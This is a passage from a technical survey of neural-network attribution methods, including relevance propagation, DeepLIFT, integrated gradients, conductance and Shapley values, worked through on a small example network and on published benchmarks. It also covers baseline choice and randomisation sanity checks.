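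The root point also serves as a baseline. Reducing all of a neuron's inputs by the same fraction, including the inhibitory ones, gives the basic rule if the neuron has no bias. Bach and colleagues observe that relevance propagation, unlike a Taylor series, does not require a second point besides the input. By the deep Taylor argument, however, a rule can still correspond to a separate implicit choice of such a point at each neuron.

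The positive-only rule gives x1 a relevance of 1 and x2 a relevance of 2, which reverses the order found by ablation. It also gives h2 no relevance, although removing h2 doubles the response. Under this rule, inhibition reduces the amount of relevance available but does not affect how it is divided. If the weight from h2 to the target were −4, so that removing x2 had no effect, x2 would still have twice the relevance of x1.

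The positive-only rule is therefore a reasonable way to find which excitatory signals supplied the activation that remained after inhibition, but it cannot identify inhibitory pathways. The deep Taylor argument does not extend to the general αβ rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that the deep Taylor work left this as an open problem, and that Ancona and colleagues' description of rules as modified gradients does not cover the αβ rule either. It proposes a solution based on a game between two players who move backwards through the network. At each neuron, the player with the turn chooses which contributing unit to move to, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The game also includes a term that rewards varied choices. In a ReLU network, the αβ scores follow from how often each player's turns lead to a unit when both play optimally.

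### How the rules perform on real images

Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16. To measure faithfulness, they divided each of 200 photographs into patches and blurred the patches one after another, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. If the relevance scores are good, the class score falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they measured faithfulness as the area between the two curves. On 50 photographs, they also compared the pixel maps for the predicted class and the second-ranked class.

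| Rule | Share of class score left to biases | Share of pixel relevance that is negative | Faithfulness | Rank correlation of the maps for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| Positive-only | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| α = 2, β = 1 (corrected) | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Random map | | | −0.001 | |

The basic rule scores barely better than chance on faithfulness. Its positive and negative values alternate from pixel to pixel, so they largely cancel within a patch. The positive-only rule scores far better, although it ignores inhibition and gave the wrong order in the five-unit network.

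The last column makes this success less impressive, because the positive-only rule ranks the pixels almost identically whichever of the two classes it explains. The choice of class affects only the first step back from the output, and after that the positive contributions lead to the same places. Such a map can score well by covering the main object, since blurring the object lowers the class score, and Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their test rewards this. Positive-only rules also do poorly on tests that randomise a network's weights.

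The positive-only rule was more stable than the basic rule in the comparison. The researchers added noise so faint to 40 photographs that the class score changed by only about five millionths. The noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off and changed which input won in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The basic rule's map changed by 1.5 percent, and the positive-only map by 0.06 percent. In the five-unit network, the positive-only scores likewise stay at 2 and 2 as h2 switches on at x2 = 1.

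These results do not carry over to every architecture. ConvNeXt-Tiny has hidden units with negative values, and sometimes all the contributions to a sum are negative. The positive-only rule then has no contributions through which to pass the relevance back, and in the median photograph it lost 45 percent of the class score. With the correction, the α = 2, β = 1 rule conserved the score, but the absolute values of its pixel relevances added up to 21 times the score. The basic rule did better here than on VGG-16. Its faithfulness was 0.216, compared with 0.063 for gradient times input. Transformers also need special rules for their attention and normalisation layers.

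### Relevance of a hidden unit and relevance through it

The backward pass can start at a hidden unit instead of an output. When it starts at h2, whose activation is 1, the basic rule gives x2 a relevance of 2 and the bias a relevance of −1. This shows that x2 raised h2's activation and the bias lowered it.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows what reaches the output through a chosen hidden unit. The backward pass starts at the output as usual, but at the chosen unit's layer, it sets the relevance of all other units to zero before continuing to the inputs. Keeping only h2 gives x2 a relevance of −6 and the bias a relevance of 3. This means that x2 lowers the response through h2, while the bias raises it by weakening the inhibition.

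For a single neuron, the two maps differ only by a factor, the neuron's relevance divided by its activation, which is −3 for h2. For a channel, this factor can vary across the image, so the two maps can highlight different places. Suppose a channel is active at two places, but the output depends only on its activity at one of them. A map that starts from the channel's activations highlights both places, while a map that starts from the output and masks the other channels highlights only the one that affects the output.

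*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) uses this distinction in genomics. The researchers trained a network to predict how accessible a stretch of 512 DNA letters is in each of 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. To find which letters contribute to the prediction for one cell type through a particular channel, they start at the output for that cell type and mask the layer's other channels. To find what the channel detects regardless of cell type, they start at its activation, so that later layers don't affect the map.

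A simulation in the same study shows that a network's output does not always use what its units encode. The researchers built a network with 32 channels, each of which detected one short DNA pattern. Sixteen of the patterns affected the simulated response. The network used eight of these, together with eight patterns that had no effect. The researchers then tested which channels carried information about the response that the rest of the layer did not. With activations, the test identified the informative channels whether or not the network used them, while with relevance it identified only the informative channels that the network used.

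They also tried ranking the channels by average relevance and taking the top eight. In almost every run, this selected at least one channel whose pattern had no effect on the response. The relevance scores correctly described the network's computation, which did use those channels, but that computation may itself rest on misleading patterns.

In the zebrafish network, the test selected 112 of 352 channels. The researchers then used relevance maps to find the DNA pattern behind each one. Several patterns matched the binding sites of proteins with known roles in the corresponding cell types, such as GATA2 in the endoderm. The network had received no information about binding sites, so these matches support the maps, but the researchers call the maps descriptive and claim no statistical guarantee for them. They had also designed the network to suit the method, leaving out max-pooling, which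 in their view disrupts conservation, and batch normalisation, which they found distorted the relevance scores.

One can also follow relevance in the opposite direction, from a part of the input to the hidden units that carried it. In the first table of this section's example, the row for h1 shows which inputs contribute to that unit. The column for x2 shows that its relevance of −2 is the sum of 4 through h1 and −6 through h2, which partly cancel. The total alone doesn't show this. Some later methods assign relevance to whole paths.

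Gibaru and Nyiri computed such columns for VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs, using the positive-only rule. The animal's head covered 21 percent of the typical image but accounted for 42 percent of the class score. Half of the head's relevance passed through only 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. The ten leading channels for the head and the ten for the body typically had only three in common. They caution that these figures describe how the rule distributes relevance and do not test the channels' causal effects.

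Upstream relevance is also useful for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. For example, the unit h1 has an activation of 3 for both (3, 0) and (0, 3), but a backward pass from h1 gives all the relevance to x1 for the first input and to x2 for the second. *PURE* (Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) uses upstream relevance to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. This can work only if the meanings reach the neuron through different units. If a single unit in the layer below already combines them, its relevance looks the same for both, and the pass has to go further back to separate them.

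### Relevance as a flow

Many rules conserve relevance, and Gibaru and Nyiri use optimal transport to explain what the choice between them amounts to. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving quantities from one distribution to another at the least cost. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections. At every hidden neuron, the relevance that arrives from above must equal the relevance that leaves towards the inputs, much as electric current is conserved where wires meet. They count biases as inputs with a fixed value of 1, so the balance is exact.

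This constraint allows infinitely many flows. In the five-unit network, h1 could receive 3 + c and h2 could receive −c for any number c. To select one, the researchers choose a reference, which is a set of values on the connections taken from the forward pass. They then look for the conserving flow whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of the reference, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the reference value on the connection from i to j is ρᵢⱼ, and the values entering each neuron do not add up to zero, the solution is:

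Rᵢ←ⱼ = (ρᵢⱼ / Σₖ ρₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The basic rule uses the forward contributions zᵢⱼ as the reference, and the positive-only rule uses only their positive parts. For the target in the example, these references are (6, −3) and (6, 0). The αβ rule corresponds to a reference that weights the positive and negative parts separately. All the rules share the conservation constraint and differ only in their reference.

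The result organises the known rules but does not establish which one to use. Some conserving flow can always match the reference's proportions exactly, so the relative entropy at the solution is always zero. The rule therefore depends entirely on the choice of reference, and Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees that the resulting scores are faithful.

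The framework does lead to new rules. Comparing the amounts on the connections with the reference, instead of the proportions at each neuron, means the flow has to balance all the layers at once. The researchers call the result Sinkhorn relevance propagation. In their example, one input feeds two hidden units equally, and the units contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The standard rules use only the last layer and send 4 through the stronger unit, while the new rule also uses the equal split in the first layer and sends about 3.3.

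On VGG-16, the version of this rule based on positive contributions was less faithful than the positive-only rule (0.329 against 0.431) and took 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16. It can also assign different relevance when the network's behaviour is unchanged. Multiplying the stronger unit's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the output the same for every input, but the relevance through that unit rises from 3.3 to about 4.3, while the positive-only rule still gives 4.

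## Baselines and integrated attributions, 2016 to 2018

An input's contribution to a response is measured against what the response would have been without the input's signal, so each method needs a value that represents the signal's absence. Gradient times activation implicitly uses zero, and deep Taylor decomposition finds a separate root point for each neuron. From 2016, researchers developed methods in which the user chooses a baseline input, and the scores divide up the difference between the response to the actual input and the response to the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares this to how people assign blame by considering what would have happened without the suspected cause.

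### DeepLIFT

*Not Just a Black Box* introduced DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) in May 2016, and Shrikumar and colleagues published a revised version in 2017. The user runs the network on a baseline input, which DeepLIFT calls the reference, so that every neuron has a reference activation. The method then explains differences from the reference, written Δ. It works backwards using multipliers, which resemble derivatives but describe large changes instead of tiny ones:

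1. In a weighted sum z = Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ + b, input i contributes wᵢ·Δxᵢ to Δz, so its multiplier is wᵢ. The bias is the same in both runs and drops out.
2. For a nonlinear function a = f(z), the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δa/Δz, the average slope between the reference and the actual value.
3. Multipliers combine by a chain rule. Along a chain of units they multiply, and where several chains connect an input to the target, their products add up.
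4. The contribution of input i is its multiplier times Δxᵢ.

In the five-unit network, with a reference of (0, 0), the multipliers of the nonlinear functions are as follows.

| Unit | Weighted sum, reference → input | Activation, reference → input | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 1 |
| h2 | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1/2 |
| t | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 1 |

The multiplier from x1 to the target is 2·1 = 2, and the multiplier from x2 is 2·1 + (−3)·(1/2) = 1/2. x1 changed by 1 and x2 by 2, so their contributions are 2 and 1, which match the falls in t when each is ablated. Gradient times input gave x2 a score of −2 because it used h2's slope of 1 at the input. The Rescale rule uses 1/2 because half of the rise in h2's weighted sum was below the unit's threshold.

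The rule also handles saturation and thresholds. In the network whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs reaches 1, the gradients at (1, 1) are zero, but DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 0.5. For the unit with a bias of −10, an input just above 10 receives a score just above 0 instead of jumping to about 10.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposed integrated gradients in 2017. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each input's average gradient by the change in that input:

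IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the inputs along the line are (α, 2α). The unit h2 switches on when x2 reaches 1, which is at α = 1/2, so the integral splits there:

- For α below 1/2, the target is t = 6α and its gradient is (2, 2).
- For α above 1/2, the target stays at 3 and its gradient is (2, −1).

The score of x1 is 1·(½·2 + ½·2) = 2, and the score of x2 is 2·(½·2 + ½·(−1)) = 1. Over the second half of the line, x1 adds 1 and x2 subtracts 1, so the target stays constant.

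The scores add up to 3, the whole response. This is completeness, and the proof takes two steps. Let g(α) be the response at the point α on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. A ReLU network's response has kinks where units switch on or off, but it is continuous, so one can integrate each straight piece separately and add the results.

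In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends 20 to 300 points and suggests using completeness as a check. With only three points in the example, at α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the scores are 2 and 0. They add up to 2 instead of 3, so three points are too few.

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass and gives the same answer on the example, but the methods can disagree. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 6, the target is inactive and all the gradients are zero. The target's activation is also 0 at the reference, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the target a multiplier of 0 and every unit a score of 0. Along the line used by integrated gradients, however, t rises to about 2.3 and then falls back to 0 as h2 grows. Integrated gradients give x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of −1.5, which correctly identifies x2 as the input that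 silences the target.

Integrated gradients also differ from DeepLIFT and relevance propagation in that they depend only on the function the network computes. The other two methods can give different input scores for two networks that produce identical outputs, because the chain rule does not hold for ratios of large differences. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats this as a serious defect, since training can produce different weights for the same function. The argument applies only to input scores, because two such networks may have entirely different hidden units, with no matching units whose scores could be compared.

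In the paper, the method also revealed a fault in a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a given protein. Several atoms of the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

### Conductance and internal influence

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients to hidden units in 2018. By the chain rule, the derivative of the response with respect to input i is a sum over the units y of any one hidden layer:

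∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ_y (∂f/∂y)·(∂y/∂xᵢ)

Substituting this into the formula for integrated gradients and keeping only the term for one unit gives the part of input i's score that passes through that unit. Adding up these parts over all inputs gives the unit's total conductance:

Cond_y(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y)·(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

| Passing through | x1 | x2 | Total conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
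| h2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The basic rule of relevance propagation assigned −6 to the corresponding entry for x2 through h2, and 3 to the bias of h2 to make up the difference. Conductance counts the inhibition only on the half of the line where h2 is active, so it assigns −3 to the entry and nothing to the bias. Each entry in this network belongs to a single path, but entries in a deeper network combine many paths, and later methods split them further.

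Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a different measure for hidden units. Their internal influence is the derivative of the response with respect to the unit, averaged over a distribution of inputs P:

χ_y(f, P) = ∫ (∂f/∂y)·P(x) dx

If P contains only one input, the measure is the ordinary gradient. If P covers the images of one class, the measure identifies units that matter for the class as a whole. The user can also choose what to explain, such as the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". In VGG-16, the channel with the most influence on this difference responded to the region of the car's top.

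To compare internal influence with conductance, one can average over the same line from the baseline to the input. In the example, this gives 2 for h1 and −3 for h2. In absolute value, h2 now ranks above h1, because internal influence does not account for how much each unit has risen, which is 3 for h1 and only 1 for h2.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can also have the wrong sign. If a unit computes y = −x and the output is y, going from x = 0 to x = 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. The unit's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that this criticism assumes completeness, which they see no reason to require of an influence measure. They hold that influence measures sensitivity, not contribution. They add that only some of the measures of voting power used by game theorists satisfy completeness.

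The reply is fair, because a positive derivative does mean that raising y would raise the output. The reply also implies that internal influence has the same limits as sensitivity.

In Leino and colleagues' own tests, internal influence worked well for finding units that matter to a whole class. They kept only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence in a layer of 4,096 neurons, set the rest to zero, and used the remaining network to recognise one class. The share of chainsaw images recognised rose from 14 percent with the full network to 71 percent. Selecting units by activation instead gave 21 percent. They chose the number of units that worked best for each class, which inflates the result, but they did the same for activation. About 1 percent of the units could be enough to match the full network on a class.

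### Computing conductance for every unit at once

The formula for conductance appears to require the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this so slow that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that these derivatives are unnecessary. Moving the sum over inputs inside the integral gives

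Cond_y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · [Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·(∂y/∂xᵢ)] dα = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y)·(dy/dα) dα

The bracket is the rate at which y changes as the input moves along the line, and one can measure this by running the network at successive points and subtracting the activations. A backward pass at each point supplies ∂f/∂y for all units together. For n steps, the score is the sum of

(∂f/∂y at step k) · (y at step k − y at step k−1)

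The researchers call this neuron integrated gradients. It applies the same integral as before to the path that the hidden layer's activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. In the example, h1 rises from 0 to 3 and the target's derivative with respect to it is 2 throughout, which gives 6. Meanwhile, h2 rises from 0 to 1 with a derivative of −3, which gives −3. Similar integrals now help estimate the effects of interventions in language models.

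### Tests on an image classifier and a sentiment classifier

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures on Inception, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied, and on a 256-filter sentiment network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The Inception correlations in the table below come from the ablation test described under gradient saliency, and the researchers ran a similar test on the sentiment network.

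They also tested whether the top-scoring filters could distinguish classes. For each of four sets of five image classes, they selected the filters with the highest scores on about 30 images per class. They then trained a linear classifier on those filters alone and tested it on about 20 other images per class. Random guessing would be 20 percent accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with ablation, Inception | Correlation with ablation, sentiment | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 10 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
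|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 57% | 76% | 84% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 49% | 62% | 73% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 47% | 49% | 60% |

Gradient times activation best predicts the effect of removing a single filter, although, as noted earlier, this test is biased towards it. Conductance selects the most informative filters, by a clear margin when only five are allowed and a small margin when 20 are. However, this second test measures the information a filter carries, which the network may not use.

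Internal influence had a negative correlation in the sentiment network because it leaves out how far a unit moves from the baseline and in which direction, and the word representations in that network were mostly negative numbers.

In a further test on Inception, the researchers removed filters in order of conductance until the predicted class changed. This took 3.7 filters on average. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When the researchers instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only five images. The conductance result shows that a few filters can be necessary for a prediction, but researchers who select whole pathways from such scores have to test separately whether they are sufficient.

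In the sentiment network, conductance also suggested what individual filters do. Nearly all filters contributed to either positive or negative judgments, but not both. Three filters had high conductance on the phrase "not good". Across about 4,000 other sentences, they were important mainly for negations and for phrases that weaken a statement, with some errors.

### The Shapley value

In the example, conductance gives h1 a score of 6, but removing h1 lowers t by only 3. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, gives a third answer. It treats the units as players who join one at a time in a random order, and it credits each with the average change that its arrival causes. If v(S) is the response when only the units in the set S have their actual values and the rest are at their baseline values, then the Shapley value of unit i among n units is

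φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. For two hidden units there are only two orders:

| Order | Change when h1 joins | Change when h2 joins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, then h2 | 0 → 6, so 6 | 6 → 3, so −3 | 3 |
| h2, then h1 | 0 → 3, so 3 | 0 → 0, so 0 | 3 |
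| Average | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

All three scores for h1 are correct, but they measure different things. Single ablation removes h1 while h2 is still active, and the target's ReLU stops the output at zero, so it falls by 3 instead of 6. Conductance measures each unit's contribution as both grow together from the baseline. The target is active along the whole path, so h1 scores 6 and h2 scores −3. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding h1 when h2 is absent, which is 6, and when h2 is present, which is 3. The methods disagree only because the two units interact at the target's threshold. Without the ReLU, all three would give h1 a score of 6 and h2 a score of −3.

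The three methods also evaluate the network in different states. Ablation and the Shapley value both use the state h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, which would require x1 to be −2 or lower. Conductance uses only states that the network reaches on inputs between the baseline and the actual input. But someone who plans to switch h1 off needs the ablation result, because the network will then be in the state that ablation uses.

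Shrikumar and colleagues built a small version of the Shapley value into DeepLIFT. Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative terms in a neuron's sum, then averages the effect of adding each group before and after the other. At the target, this gives h1 a score of 4.5 and h2 −1.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 6, where the Rescale rule gave only zeros, it gives 7 and −7.

They tested RevealCancel on simulated DNA sequences containing binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. One of the network's outputs was meant to respond only if both patterns were present. For this output, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, and RevealCancel corrected this. But RevealCancel can also give scores to noise that never crosses a neuron's threshold, so they preferred the Rescale rule in the early layers.

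The RevealCancel rule agrees exactly with the Shapley value only at the layer where one applies it. In the example, passing the RevealCancel scores down to the inputs gives x1 and x2 1.5 each, but their Shapley values for the whole network are 2 and 1. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the same problem for a related method. If a network multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, symmetry requires a score of 1/3 each. But a layer-by-layer method gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs and then multiplies the result by the third.

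| Measure, with a baseline of zero | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 6 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients and conductance | 6 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Fall in t under single ablation | 3 | −3 | 2 | 1 |

Interactions of this kind affect larger networks too. In their 2018 paper, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje point out that completeness guarantees the right total only if all the neurons in a layer return to baseline. They tested partial resets on a handwritten-digit classifier by returning the 10 percent of neurons furthest from baseline to their baseline values. In the second convolutional layer, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel in the fully connected layers predicted the resulting change with 43 percent less error than neuron integrated gradients. In the first layer, it had only 8 percent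 less error. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and integration with ten steps took 564 seconds, though the researchers note that better batching would narrow the gap.

The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, give zero to inputs that do not affect the function, treat interchangeable inputs alike, and give a sum of functions the sum of their scores. Sundararajan and Najmi show that either one becomes the only acceptable method under a suitable further requirement, so formal requirements do not settle the choice between them. For integrated gradients, the further requirement is that scores be proportional to the inputs when the response depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For the Shapley value, it is that raising an input must not lower its score if the response never falls when that input rises.

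Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit for the same response differently. For the cube of x1 + x2 at the point (5, 1), where the response is 216, integrated gradients give 180 to x1 and 36 to x2, in the ratio 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. The difference can be much larger, as when the function returns the smaller of two numbers. If the numbers are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley values give each number half. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the integrated gradients result misleading because the output depends on both numbers, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

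Shapley values take more computation than integrated gradients. The number of sets in the Shapley formula doubles with each additional unit, and even a single random order requires one run of the network per unit. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that is 10,000 runs per order, compared with at most a few hundred gradient computations for integrated gradients.

### Choosing a baseline

The scores also depend on the baseline. The next table shows the integrated gradients and conductance scores for the same response of 3 with four baselines.

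| Baseline (x1, x2) | t at the baseline | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | −1 | 4 | −3 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

Every row is complete, since the scores for each layer add up to 3 minus the response at the baseline. In the third row, h2 inhibits the target but has no score because it was just as active at the baseline.

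One response is to accept this dependence and choose the baseline to fit the question. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of an applicant refused a loan. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age receives no score, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. Higgs and colleagues see an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the comparison clear.

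Often, though, the user wants a baseline that means "no signal", and zero may not mean that. A zero baseline cannot highlight a black ball, and the same problem occurs in medical imaging. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that dark skin lesions are a sign of melanoma but receive almost no score with a black baseline. More generally, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* explains that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from one that happens to have the baseline's value, because the baseline has to be a possible input.

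Using the mean of the data as the baseline avoids some arbitrary choices. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that a gender feature's score depends on which gender is coded 0 if the baseline is zero, but not if it is the mean. However, the mean makes any feature with an average value look unimportant, and it may be unlike any real input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that the mean of the ImageNet photographs is a uniform grey image. It adds that the line from an unrealistic baseline to the input passes through points unlike the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

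Expected gradients, one of the remedies reviewed in *FRInGe* (2026), averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. The result depends less on any one baseline, but averaging can hide real effects. For example, x2 has scores of 1 and −1 in the first two rows of the table, so its average score is 0.

Others look for one baseline that suits the particular input. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, a low score for the disease is not enough. The baseline should also be realistic and closely resemble the original image, such as the same scan without the disease. Realism matters because, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns, tiny, carefully designed changes can bring a class score to zero without removing anything visible, and the explanation would then describe those changes. The drawback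 is that the explanation also depends on how well the healthy image is generated.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces the straight-line path with one that introduces coarse structure before fine detail. On 500 ImageNet images, the faithfulness score of ordinary integrated gradients was 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the mean colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image. With the new path, the scores ranged only from 0.31 to 0.35. This is good evidence that the straight line causes part of the sensitivity to the baseline. The new path cannot remove the dependence shown in the table, where the totals themselves differ.

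Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) applied neuron integrated gradients to MonoBERT, a language model that judges whether a passage answers a search query. They looked for a baseline at which the model would be undecided, and measured the gap between its probabilities for "relevant" and "not relevant" on 1,000 examples. The average gap was 1 for the original texts. Replacing only the query left it at 1, setting all the word representations to zero reduced it to 0.67, and replacing every word with a padding symbol reduced it to 0.21. They chose padding, the closest to neutral of the options they tried. By completeness, the neurons' scores account only for the difference in the model's output between the original and padded texts, so they don't explain any preference the model still has on the padded text.

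## Tests that relevance rules failed, and the replies, from 2018

Conservation and completeness require scores to have the right total but do not guarantee that the scores depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this risk with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output closely resembles the maps that some attribution methods produce. The paper therefore proposed testing a method by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes.

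### Randomising a network layer by layer

The main version of the test, called cascading randomisation, resets the output layer to random weights, then also the layer below it, and so on down to the input. After each step, it computes a new map and compares it with the original. Another version resets a single layer and leaves the others trained. A map that stays the same when the network can no longer classify anything cannot help someone find out what the network learned.

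The researchers tested Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 blocks, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity between the two maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, using both signed and absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical, and compared the edges in the two maps.

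| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM (weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients) | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the two methods above) | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The signs change almost at once, but the outline of the image remains |

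The last row shows how much the result depends on the measure. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation for these two methods fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. When absolute values were used, it stayed high, and a viewer could still recognise the bird in the photograph after several blocks. This happens because both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still resembles the original, especially if the background is zero, as in pictures of digits.

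Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Their gradient maps differed greatly from those of normally trained networks. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so its maps looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

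A network with one convolutional layer shows where the edges come from. If the network applies a 3 × 3 filter and adds up the ReLU outputs, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, even if the filter is random.

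### Why positive-only maps become alike

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several forms of relevance propagation also fail the randomisation test, including the positive-only rule and deep Taylor decomposition. They also found a bug in the original study's code that had kept guided backpropagation maps identical in the early layers. In their own test, however, the guided backpropagation map still did not change when they randomised the last layer.

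Their main contribution is an explanation of why the positive-only rule fails. For a given input, passing relevance down one layer with this rule amounts to multiplying it by a matrix. Each column belongs to one neuron and holds the shares of its relevance that go to the units below. The shares cannot be negative, and they add up to 1 if the biases take nothing. Suppose that neurons p and q each feed on two units, with these shares:

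Z = [ 0.7  0.4 ; 0.3  0.6 ]

The semicolon separates the rows, so p sends 70 percent of its relevance to the first unit and 30 percent to the second, while q sends 40 and 60 percent. If the layers further down have the same shares, Z², Z³ and so on give the shares of relevance that reach the two units after two, three and more layers. For example, the first unit's share of p's relevance after two layers is 0.7·0.7 + 0.4·0.3 = 0.61.

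| Layers passed | Map of p | Map of q | Difference between the first entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 | 0.008 |

After one layer, p and q rank the two units in opposite orders. After four, their maps are almost the same.

The same thing happens when each layer has a different matrix. Let C be the product of the matrices from the input up to some layer, so that its columns are the maps of that layer's neurons. Adding a layer with matrix Z gives C·Z, and each of its columns is a weighted average of the columns of C. An average lies between the things it averages, so the maps of higher neurons cannot spread further apart than the maps below them. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as the edges of a cone that narrows with every layer until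 only one direction is left.

Their theorem states that the product approaches a rank-one matrix c·γᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any starting relevance v gives (γᵀv)·c, so v changes only the scale and sign of the pattern c. Researchers normalise maps before displaying them, which removes the scale, so the later layers can visibly affect only the sign of the whole map.

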